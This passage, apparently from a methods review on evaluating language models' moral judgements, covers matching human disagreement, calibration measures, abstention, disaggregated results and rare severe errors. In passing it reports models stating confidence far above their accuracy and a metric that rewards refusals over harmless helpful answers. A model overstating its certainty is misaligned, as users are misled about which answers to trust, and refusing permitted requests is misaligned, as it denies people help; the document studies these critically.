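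Repeated runs show the verdicts users will receive, whereas stated percentages show the model's estimate of how people would judge. A model may answer "wrong" 20 times out of 20 and still correctly estimate that 45% of people would disagree. Token probabilities are the hardest to interpret, because a probability of 0.5 may be a prediction that people are evenly divided or may reflect uncertainty about which verdict they all share.

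### How close a perfect model could get

The human distribution is an estimate from a limited number of people. If 60% of a population would choose A and a researcher asks ten of its members, the share choosing A in the sample will differ from 60% by about 12 percentage points on average. Even a model that matched the population's 60–40 split exactly would have an average distance of about 0.12 on such cases instead of 0. If the researcher also estimates the model's share from 20 runs, the average rises to about 0.15. With 100 people and the model's share known exactly, it would be about 0.04.

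Ten people can also produce the wrong label. If the population is split 60–40, the minority answer wins 17% of ten-person votes, and another 20% end in a tie. If 10% of the population disagrees with the majority, ten people will still all agree about a third of the time, so a unanimous vote doesn't prove consensus.

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) worked out how to estimate the best achievable score without asking more people. The task is to predict how users' judgements of an anecdote divided among the five verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole, a forum that later studies also used. The dataset has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements, but half of the anecdotes have eight judgements or fewer.

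Their yardstick is an imaginary oracle that knows the true proportions for every anecdote but not which users happened to comment. If Nᵢ people judged anecdote i, and pᵢ stands for the true proportions, the observed counts Yᵢ follow

Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ), with pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α)

The multinomial distribution describes random draws from fixed proportions. The Dirichlet distribution describes how those proportions vary from one anecdote to another, and Lourie and colleagues estimated its parameters α from the whole dataset. For each anecdote, they combined this distribution with the actual votes to get a range of plausible true proportions, then calculated the oracle's average score over that range. In three sets of simulations where they knew the true cross-entropy, their estimate was within about 1% of it, even with three judges per case.

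They applied the method to the anecdotes and to a simpler task, in which crowd workers chose the less ethical of two briefly described actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table gives cross-entropies, so lower values are better.

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Best model of 2020 | 1.030 | 0.566 |
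| Estimated best achievable | 0.742 | 0.498 |

The last row shows that the model could have improved by at most 0.288 on the anecdotes. Without that row, a reader might think it was 1.030 away from perfection. Human performance would have been a poor substitute for the oracle, because one person can't easily guess how a crowd will vote. People reached an F1 score of 0.490 for picking the top verdict on the anecdotes, while the oracle reached an estimated 0.707.

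The estimated ceiling depends on the judges being independent. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, but people could still read earlier comments before replying. The method also counts careless votes and misread stories as part of the spread, so a low ceiling doesn't prove deep moral disagreement.

### Results on cases that divide people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models, all now old, with 51,776 judgements of 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, an average of 32 per dilemma. They kept only judgements that called the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and they asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The average distance between a model's answers and the human judgements was 0.23 to 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.29 to 0.33 for Anthropic's. Drawing each answer from a randomly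 chosen model lowered it to 0.22. GPT-4o-mini's distance was 0.25 at a temperature of 1 but 0.34 at 0, where its answers hardly vary.

The models agreed less with people when people disagreed more with each other. Where at least 90% of judges agreed, the models' answers stayed close to theirs. Where people split almost evenly, the distance between the models' answers and people's was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the mixed panel. On those dilemmas, the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

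Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are split equally among five bands of human agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A model that always gave the majority verdict would differ from people by about 0.05 in the top band and 0.45 in the bottom one, for an average of 0.25. A model that tossed a coin would also average 0.25, but its error would be about 0.45 in the top band and 0.05 in the bottom one. OpenAI's models did hardly better than either baseline on average, so the breakdown by agreement is needed to tell which one they resemble.

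The decline is partly arithmetic, because a model that nearly always repeats one verdict will match the spread of human answers less closely as people become more divided, even if it understands the hard cases as well as the easy ones. The result shows that the models' answers vary less than people's in divisive cases, but not that the models' moral judgement is worse in those cases.

Some of the gap may also come from how Russo and colleagues prepared the texts. To stop models that had seen the forum in training from recognising it, they had GPT-4o-mini retell every post and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognised. The models therefore judged retellings of posts that people had judged in their original form. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of the same forum found that retelling posts could change a fifth or more of models' verdicts.

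Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by varying the moral values in the prompt. For each topic, they sampled sets of values in proportion to how often people had mentioned them, and told the model to judge by a different set each time. The average distance between the model's spread of answers and the human one fell from 0.22 to 0.08. Extra randomness can't fully explain this, because randomness alone would make the clear cases worse. But the values came from people's comments in the same dataset, so the method might work less well on new dilemmas.

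*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found even less variety. The researchers wrote 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. They asked ten people about each request and ran each of 25 models on it 20 times. The requests concern social advice rather than right and wrong as such. In one, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an anxious team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

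When the ten people split evenly, a model's own 20 answers still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Sampling noise can't account for this, since a model split 50–50 would show about 59% agreement over 20 runs. Agreement was also high across ten models from different families, never falling below 83%, so switching assistants is unlikely to give a user a second opinion.

Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one option, so the study doesn't show how often a model would describe both sides in ordinary use. They report that even some leading models went against a strong human consensus in 15% to 20% of cases. A consensus of eight people out of ten is weak evidence of broad agreement, though, because ten people drawn from a population split 60–40 will give the majority option at least eight votes one time in six. Some of these failures may therefore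 be on cases where people are quite divided.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in Takemoto's earlier study of runaway-car dilemmas, models' preferences were almost deterministic, while people's were more graded.

### Should a model match the spread?

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They argue that ordinary training treats differences between people as noise around an average preference, when those differences are information about what people value. Matching the population's spread of answers is essential when a model stands in for that population, for example to try out a survey. They also consider diversity of views good in itself and think AI systems should support it.

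LaCroix and Luccioni argue that data on people's moral verdicts describe how a group responds but cannot establish how anyone ought to act. They criticise *Scruples* for suggesting that models can learn "basic ethical understanding" from such data, and add that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design.

The model closest to public opinion is not necessarily the most ethical. If 30% of a population approved of beating servants, a model with a distance of zero from that population would approve of it 30% of the time. Majority labels have the same problem, because they also come from opinion, and they hide how many people disagreed. If dilemmas have no right answer, that is a reason to stop scoring models against one. Lourie and colleagues say they aim to predict what a community will think, and they warn that one community's norms may not suit another. Researchers who report distance as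 a measure of such prediction avoid claiming that the community is right.

Even as a description, the distance between a model's answers and human judgements depends on whose judgements are used. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are people who are online and comfortable discussing private matters in public. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, but don't answer. LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because that forces them to say whose values they mean. Evaluators can do the same by naming the population next to every distance they report.

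There is also the practical objection, which Sorensen and colleagues partly concede, that an adviser should not answer at random. If two sisters describe the same quarrel to a model whose answers match a 55–45 split in human judgements, they will get opposite verdicts 49.5% of the time. An evaluator who tests for consistency would count a noise floor that high as a serious defect.

Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that matching the spread of human judgements is a diagnostic, not a target. They don't want an assistant to choose its advice at random, but they point out that a model with millions of users pushes them all the same way if it always takes one side of an open question. Sorensen and colleagues offer an alternative, Overton pluralism, in which a single reply presents every reasonable answer. Such a model can be consistent without hiding the disagreement. Somebody still has to decide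 which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice would give fringe views the same standing as widely held ones.

Evaluators can measure consistency separately from the model's estimate of human disagreement, so that the two don't conflict. They can repeat a question to see whether the verdict is stable, and ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer to see whether it recognises the disagreement. For an adviser, a stable answer that includes a good estimate of the disagreement seems better than a verdict that changes between runs.

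### Reasons behind a matching spread

A small distance is little evidence of why a model answers as it does, because a model could match a 55–45 split by picking verdicts at random in those proportions. Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations. The ten most common values made up 35.2% of people's mentions and 81.6% of the models'. Autonomy alone made up 5.5% of people's mentions and 22.3% of the models'. Thousands of commenters will naturally mention more values than ten models do, but the difference is large.

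Human distributions make it possible to use contrast pairs on cases without an agreed label. Suppose 55% of people blame a woman for missing her brother's wedding, and 80% blame her if she had promised to be there. If a model estimates 60% for the first version and 82% for the second, the promise raises its estimate nearly as much as it raises the human figure. An estimate of 60% for both versions would be close on the first but would miss the effect of the promise.

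## What does calibration mean when people disagree?

A model that gets 80% of moral cases right would be more useful if it could tell users which answers to doubt. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But a correct verdict is harder to define when people disagree about the case.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With N cases in bins B₁ … B_M,

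ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gets 320 of 400 cases right and reports only three levels of confidence:

| Model's confidence | Cases | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 74 (74%) | 6 points |
| 98% | 200 | 186 (93%) | 5 points |

Its ECE is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 points. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would typically show an ECE of about 2 points, because each bin contains a limited number of cases.

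The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the model in the table scores 0.143. A second model that reports 80% confidence on every case and gets 80% of them right has a perfect ECE of 0, so ECE alone would rank it first, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.16. Its confidence is correct on average but useless for deciding which answers to trust.

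### An oracle that looks badly calibrated

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE is misleading on divisive cases when evaluators score verdicts against the majority label. Their premise is that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people's judgements divide.

Expected calibration error (ECE), when computed against majority labels, penalizes an oracle that reports exactly how people's judgments are split. If 60% of people answer "wrong" and 40% "not wrong", the oracle gives "wrong" a probability of 60%. The majority label is also "wrong", so the oracle's verdict counts as correct. The same happens on every case with a 60–40 split, so its accuracy in the 60% bin is 100%, and ECE makes it look underconfident by 40 points. A model that gives the majority label a probability of 100% on these cases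 has an ECE of zero, even though 40% of people disagree with that label, and the oracle would have to misreport the split to get the same score.

Baan and colleagues confirmed this on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, none about ethics. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The oracle's ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that chose the majority answer only 74% of the time, had a better ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by one factor, cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the human judgement distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of the predictions matched that distribution almost exactly.

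The majority label causes the problem more than the formulas do. The table shows the results over many 60–40 cases if an evaluator instead scores each case against one randomly chosen person.

| | Model that reports 60% | Model that reports 100% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, majority labels | 40 points | 0 |
| Brier score, majority labels | 0.16 | 0 |
| ECE, one random person per case | 0 | 40 points |
| Brier score, one random person per case | 0.24 | 0.40 |

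The argument also assumes that the model's probability represents a share of people. If the evaluator instead asked for the chance that most of 100 annotators would answer "wrong", the correct reply for a population split 60–40 would be about 97%, and a model that replied 60% really would be underconfident. ECE with majority labels is a fair test of that narrower prediction. Using majority labels also does little harm on ETHICS, because its main test leaves out cases that divide people.

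### Comparing the model with people on each case

Baan and colleagues propose checking calibration separately for each case. A model is calibrated on a case if the probability it gives each verdict equals the share of people who choose that verdict. They measure the error in three ways. The strictest is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The second compares their entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

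H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

With two verdicts, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 for a 90–10 split, 0.97 for 60–40 and 1 for an even split. If a model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% on a case where people split 60–40, the difference is 0.47 − 0.97 = −0.50, so the model is more decisive than people. Entropy doesn't depend on which verdict is ahead, so a model that reversed the human proportions would have a difference of zero. The third measure is therefore how often the model ranks all the verdicts in the same order as people do. With two verdicts, this is the same as accuracy.

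All three measures require many judgements per case. At 100 per case, an ethics test with 400 cases needs 40,000 judgements, compared with 2,000 if five workers label each case. The Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected average 32 judgements each, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a case with a 60–40 split. With 100 judgements it would be about 5 points. Baan and colleagues consider the extra annotation worth its cost, at least for a small test set.

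Collecting one judgement per case requires fewer annotations, but it can only test calibration on average. Suppose 80% of people answer "wrong" on half of the cases and 40% do on the other half. A model that predicts 60% for every case will have an ECE near zero, although it is 20 points off on each one.

Even 100 judgements don't explain a split. A 60–40 division may combine two communities that are each nearly unanimous.

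### What a confidence of 60% could mean

Suppose a model is 60% confident that Nina was wrong to borrow her neighbour's car. That number could express several kinds of uncertainty:

| What the model is unsure about | What the 60% would mean | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | There is a 60% chance that the neighbour had refused | Finding out what happened |
| Which moral view is right | Views on which the act was wrong have a combined 60% chance of being correct | No agreed answer exists |
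| What people would say | 60% of people would call it wrong | A survey |

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability or noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of a model's knowledge (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). Disagreement among annotators would normally count as aleatoric, but that classification leaves open whether one side is mistaken. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as unwanted because it makes models less reliable, but describes some uncertainty about conflicting norms and changing values as essential.

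Philosophers describe uncertainty about which moral view is right with credences, or degrees of belief, in different ethical theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) uses credences that sum to 1 and discusses rules for acting on them. One rule weights each theory's rating of an action by the credence in that theory:

value of action a = Σ (credence in theory t) × (rating of a by t)

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that rates breaking a promise at +2 and 0.4 in one that rates it at −10, while both rate keeping the promise at 0. The expected value of breaking it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8, so the model should advise keeping the promise, even though its credences imply that breaking it is probably permissible. Its confidence in a moral claim can therefore differ from the firmness of its advice. Calculating the expected value requires a common scale for the two theories,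 which is hard to justify.

Evaluators can test a model's confidence about facts and about people's opinions, but they can't test its credence in a moral theory in the same way, because there is no agreed set of answers to score it against. A report on calibration should therefore give the exact question the model answered. A model could interpret "How confident are you?" as being about any of these three kinds of uncertainty, while "What percentage of people would call this wrong?" is only about people's opinions.

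### Do models register which cases are contested?

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) compared 28 models, all now old, on cases with a clear answer and cases without one. Most were much less certain on the ambiguous cases, but most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly confident on both kinds.

In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues tested 32 open models on dilemmas about a runaway car. They defined confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability a model assigned to its preferred option, so confidence is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. They generated 1,000 dilemmas to isolate each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives. Confidence varied more between models than between factors. Most Gemma models were confident regardless of the factor, while Llama models tended to be less confident. People strongly prefer to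 save more lives but are much less sure whether a car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, which suggests that their confidence reflected their training more than the difficulty of the choice.

Kwon and colleagues then added randomness by switching off some connections inside each model as it answered, a technique called dropout. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, measured by the same distance over nine effects that Takemoto used. Kwon and colleagues conclude that making models less overconfident brings their decisions closer to people's.

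Their own breakdown of the uncertainty makes that explanation doubtful. They divide a model's total entropy into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy on each dilemma + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. Suppose a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 90% on every dilemma. Its total entropy and its average entropy per dilemma are both 0.47, so its mutual information is zero. If it instead gives 90% to "Case 1" on half of the dilemmas and to "Case 2" on the rest, its average entropy per dilemma stays the same but its total entropy rises to 1. The increase is all mutual information. Dropout had a similar effect on the real models, raising total entropy and mutual information but leaving average entropy per dilemma almost unchanged. The models were therefore about as confident in individual choices as before, but dropout may have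 weakened a tendency to pick the same option. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout worsened the match on some factors, including age, and can make decisions more erratic.

A more practical use of uncertainty is to predict which verdicts a change in wording will reverse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran Reddit dilemmas 15 times on each of four models. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts in runs 2 to 15 and counted how often perturbations flipped the verdict from run 1. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so entropy explained between 5% and 24% of the variation in flips.

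Keeping run 1 separate matters because, if it happened to give an unusual verdict, including it would raise the entropy, and later answers would count as flips simply for returning to the usual verdict. A correlation calculated from the same runs can therefore be higher without being better evidence, so readers should check whether a paper's correlation was calculated this way.

Their statistical model predicted flip rates of 15% to 25% for cases with almost no entropy and 35% to 55% for cases with a normalised entropy of 0.4. If 1 on this scale means an even spread over all five verdicts, 0.4 corresponds to a 65–35 split between two of them. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). Much of the flipping that entropy predicts may therefore be the noise floor. Users can still treat high entropy as a sign that a verdict is unstable, but a stable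 verdict can also flip when somebody rewrites the story.

### Stated confidence

How sure a model sounds can be a poor guide to whether it is right, but users rarely see token probabilities or 15 runs of the same question. In tests without moral cases, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a possible reason. The models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was correct, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence.

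Evidence from moral cases is thinner. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) tested a small model from 2024, which rated its confidence between 6 and 9 out of 10 in all 31 answers to dilemmas. The study ran each prompt once and did not compare these ratings with those on easy cases, so it can't show whether the model's confidence falls when people disagree.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words of doubt, such as "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "clearly", in models' explanations. Retelling a post in the third person changed more verdicts than any other rewriting of the story, yet the explanations sounded slightly more certain. The shift was less than one word per thousand, so few readers would notice it, but the explanations didn't express more doubt when the verdicts became less reliable.

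### Declining to give a verdict

A model can also express uncertainty by abstaining. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let people and models choose a coin flip when deciding which patient should receive a transplant. People expressed indecision more widely than the models did. Indecision may be a sign that a choice needs more thought, and that sign is lost when a model always picks a patient.

An option to abstain doesn't always stop models from making unsupported assumptions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preferences when the information given didn't determine an answer. Instead of abstaining, the models made assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering an explicit "uncertain" option eliminated this behavior in some settings but not in others.

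Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models on unaltered Reddit posts. They found no verdict in 21.0% of answers when the models received only the post, but in 0.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict. The 21.0% is probably too high, because the model that classified the answers overused "no verdict". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar weakness in coding by models. Different coders agreed on which side an answer took, but not always on whether it took a side.

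An abstention rate of 15% could mean that a model abstains on hard cases or that it avoids certain topics. Evaluators can distinguish the two by reporting abstentions separately for cases where people agree and cases where they disagree. They should also report accuracy with abstentions counted as errors, so that a model can't improve its score by skipping hard cases.

### Calibrated for the wrong reasons

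A model can be well calibrated without judging for good reasons. The invented models P and Q both score 80%, although P judges by the owner's consent and Q by the harshness of the verb. If both report 80% confidence every time, they have the same Brier score and an ECE of zero. A model could even learn to recognise divisive cases by a shortcut, such as lowering its confidence whenever a story mentions a wedding.

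Calibration can show whether a model is less confident about contested cases, but researchers need to change the cases to find out why. Suppose a story leaves it unclear whether Nina's neighbour lent her the car. If a researcher adds a text message in which he offers it, the model should become more confident that she did nothing wrong. It should not become more confident if the researcher adds only that the car was blue.

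## What do results show when they are broken down?

Suppose a test contains 300 cases about honesty and 100 about loyalty, and a model gets 80% of them right. Separate scores for the two topics might look like this:

| | Cases | Right | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 300 | 285 | 95% | ±2.5 points |
| Loyalty | 100 | 35 | 35% | ±9.3 points |
| All cases | 400 | 320 | 80% | ±3.9 points |

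The 80% figure doesn't describe the model's performance on either topic. The gap between the topics is 60 ± 10 points, far too large to be noise. With two possible verdicts, random guessing would get about half of the loyalty cases right, so a score of 35% means that the model leans towards the wrong verdict, for instance by excusing nearly everyone who lets down a friend.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, recommend publishing such disaggregated results alongside or instead of aggregate scores. They cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. Likewise, the model in the table would score 65% on a test with equal numbers of honesty and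 loyalty cases.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

An average over all 400 cases gives honesty three times the weight of loyalty only because the test's makers wrote three times as many honesty cases. Averaging the two topic scores instead gives the topics equal weight, which is also a choice. Burnell and colleagues complain that researchers seldom explain such choices.

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, show how much can depend on them. A researcher who compares systems that recommend films, say, can average over ratings, over users or over films, and may reach contradictory conclusions about which system is best. The same can happen in an ethics evaluation. Here model T is the one from the first table, and model U is a rival:

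| | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (300 cases) | 95% | 72% |
| Loyalty (100 cases) | 35% | 76% |
| Average over cases | 80% | 73% |
| Average over topics | 65% | 74% |

T leads by 7 ± 6 points on one average, and U leads by 9 ± 7 on the other. Which model is better depends on how much loyalty matters for the intended use, so more data would not settle the question. An evaluator could weight the topics by how often users ask about them, but bad advice on a rare topic may do great harm. Reporting the topic scores lets readers apply their own weights.

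### Who chooses the categories?

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices involved in breaking down results, mostly with examples from face recognition. One choice is who does the evaluation. Developers know their system well and can test its components separately. Outsiders usually see only its outputs, but their results may be more credible, and they may notice groups that the developers overlooked.

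Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns worth testing. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. Confirmatory evaluations are difficult because they have to account for everything else that could affect the results.

When ethics evaluators compare a model's scores in different roles, they can't always tell whether the role caused the difference. MoReBench, for example, includes dilemmas in which the model advises somebody and others in which it acts as an agent. If the advice cases were mostly about families and the agent cases mostly about companies, a difference in scores could come from the role or the topic. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. If everyone who wears glasses is also badly lit, evaluators can't tell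 from the results whether the glasses or the lighting causes the errors.

An evaluator can separate the effect of role from the effect of topic by writing each case twice, once with the model as adviser and once with the model making the decision. Suppose a model advises an accountant to report a fraud in 90 of 100 cases, but reports it in only 60 when the model is the accountant. The topic is the same, so the role probably explains the difference. Using only company cases would also keep the topic constant, but could miss a difference that appears only in family cases.

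Another choice is whose judgements to use as labels. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, and an act is called acceptable by 70% of the larger group but only 20% of the smaller one. Overall, 60% call the act acceptable, so "acceptable" becomes the label, although most of the smaller group disagrees. A model can then raise its accuracy by matching the larger group's judgements. Scoring the model's verdicts separately against each group's majority would reveal this.

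Barocas and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, and warn that a breakdown is meaningless when they are wrong in unknown ways. This problem is more serious in ethics than in face recognition, because people often disagree about which ethical labels are correct. A model that scores low on loyalty may judge it badly, or may agree with people who weren't asked to label the examples.

### One model in 107 languages

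In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate 460 dilemmas about a runaway car into 107 languages and tested 19 models, all now old. For each language, they measured how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit and high-status people over low-status people. They compared these six shares with the choices of participants in the Moral Machine experiment, using the same kind of distance measure that Takemoto applied to nine factors.

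The distance runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each of the six preferences. Only three models, all from the Llama family, had an overall distance below 0.6. For the closest of them, Llama 3.1 70B, it varied considerably between languages:

| Language | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 0.38 |
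| Hindi | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.54 |
| English | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.68 |

Jin and colleagues expected models to do worse in less widely used languages, but for most models they found no significant correlation between the distance and the number of speakers. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text a model has learned from in that language. Hindi, for example, has many more speakers than Dutch but much less text on the web.

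The distances also combine differences in human preferences between countries with differences in model answers between languages. Jin and colleagues matched each country's human preferences with the model preferences for the languages spoken there. Even a model that gave identical answers in every language would have different distances if people in different countries disagreed. Other results show that answers did change between languages. Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over pets in most languages, but it gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino.

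Some of this variation may come from wording. Jin and colleagues tested two Llama models on five paraphrases of the dilemmas in 14 languages. The models made the same choice on at least four of the five versions in only 75.9% of cases. Translation also changes the wording and may introduce mistakes. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher could check whether answers vary more between languages than between paraphrases in one language.

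Each model's overall distance is an average weighted by number of speakers, so a model could give very different advice in Icelandic without visibly affecting its overall result.

### Rare but serious errors

Accuracy treats approving of a poisoning and condemning a white lie as equal errors. Evaluators can instead sort errors by severity, ideally using ratings that people gave the cases before seeing any model's answers. The direction of an error also matters, because wrongly condemning an innocent act hurts the person who asked, while excusing a harmful one may hurt somebody else.

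Error rates make large differences easier to see. A model with 99% accuracy and one with 90% both look accurate, but the second makes ten times as many errors. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest reporting relative as well as absolute differences.

Rare errors are hard to measure with a test of ordinary size. If a model makes no grave errors in n independent cases, the highest rate q that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

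(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no gravely wrong answers in 400 test cases, its true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 0.75%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would give about 7,500 gravely wrong answers in a million similar conversations. To have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs to test about 3,000 cases.

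The more dangerous model can also have the higher average when graders score answers on a scale. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, which graders score from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (excellent). One model scores 80 every time. The other scores 85 on 990 answers and 0 on ten, so its average is higher, at about 84. A tail measure is calculated from only the worst results, such as the average of the worst 1% of answers, which is 80 for the first model and 0 for the second.

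Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* that evaluators should report the spread and tails of scores. They tested three models from 2024 with ethically sensitive requests, adding pressure over several rounds, such as a deadline or a conflict of interest. In one set of results, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had similar average robustness scores (0.46 and 0.48), but DeepSeek-V3's scores varied more (a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.18). LLaMA-3-8B had the highest average (0.62) and the smallest standard deviation (0.12).

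These figures are not a reliable ranking. Another table in the same paper puts GPT-4o first with 0.93 and LLaMA last with 0.54, and many of the remaining tables contain algebraic symbols where the numbers should be. The scoring is also questionable. No people judged the answers for the robustness score. Software looked for toxic language, 24 patterns of unsafe advice and common phrases of refusal, and combined them as

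robustness = max(0, 1 − deviation + refusal)

where deviation combines the toxicity and unsafe-advice scores. A harmless refusal therefore scores higher than a harmless answer that helps the user. The case for measuring tails is sound without this experiment, but the experiment doesn't show which model has the worst ones.

Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of unusually bad answers, because unusually good ones raise it as much. A count of grave errors, with its uncertainty interval, is easier to interpret.

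### False findings in small groups

The usual objection to breakdowns is that anyone who divides a test finely enough will find a weakness. Five moral topics, four languages and two roles make 40 combinations, so a test with 400 cases has only ten per combination if they are spread evenly. A score of 80% on ten cases has a margin of error of about ±25 points. Even with larger groups, an evaluator who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false finding when no real differences exist (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the comparisons are independent).

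Burnell and colleagues accept this and recommend large and varied sets of cases, categories chosen in advance and a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the interval around the loyalty score of 35% widens from ±9 to ±14 points. The model's weakness on loyalty is still obvious, but a gap of 10 points might no longer be significant.

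Partial pooling moves each group's score towards the overall score, and moves uncertain scores further:

pooled score = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's score, and t is the typical distance between a group's true score and the overall score. If t is 10 points, the loyalty score moves from 35% to 43%. A score of 60% on a group of only 20 cases moves to 71%, because chance could easily explain its distance from the overall score of 80%.

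Evaluators can estimate t from the results if there are enough groups, usually with the mixed models that NIST recommends for other purposes. Pooling can make a real failure in a small group look milder, so a report should also include the raw score and number of cases. Neither pooling nor a correction can replace more data. The test would need about 350 loyalty cases to narrow the interval around the loyalty score to ±5 points.

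### Disputed categories

Categories chosen in advance can still be the wrong ones. Many researchers borrow theirs from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists dispute how many foundations there are and how distinct they are. Many cases also fit more than one category. If an employee lies to protect a colleague, the case is about both honesty and loyalty, and the scores for both topics depend on where the evaluator puts it.

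Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar choice between social categories, such as gender, and observable properties, such as hair length. People contest the social categories, but these are often what matters for injustice. Ethics evaluators can record observable facts, such as whether somebody lies or has made a promise, alongside broader topics like loyalty. Annotators will probably agree more on the facts, but the topics are closer to what readers want to know.

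The choice of categories matters less when evaluators publish the model's answer to every case, because a reader who rejects moral foundations, for example, can regroup the cases and recalculate the scores. Burnell and colleagues call for publishing these answers and cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also calls for this, and offers an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items as proof that it is feasible.

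### From a pattern to a reason

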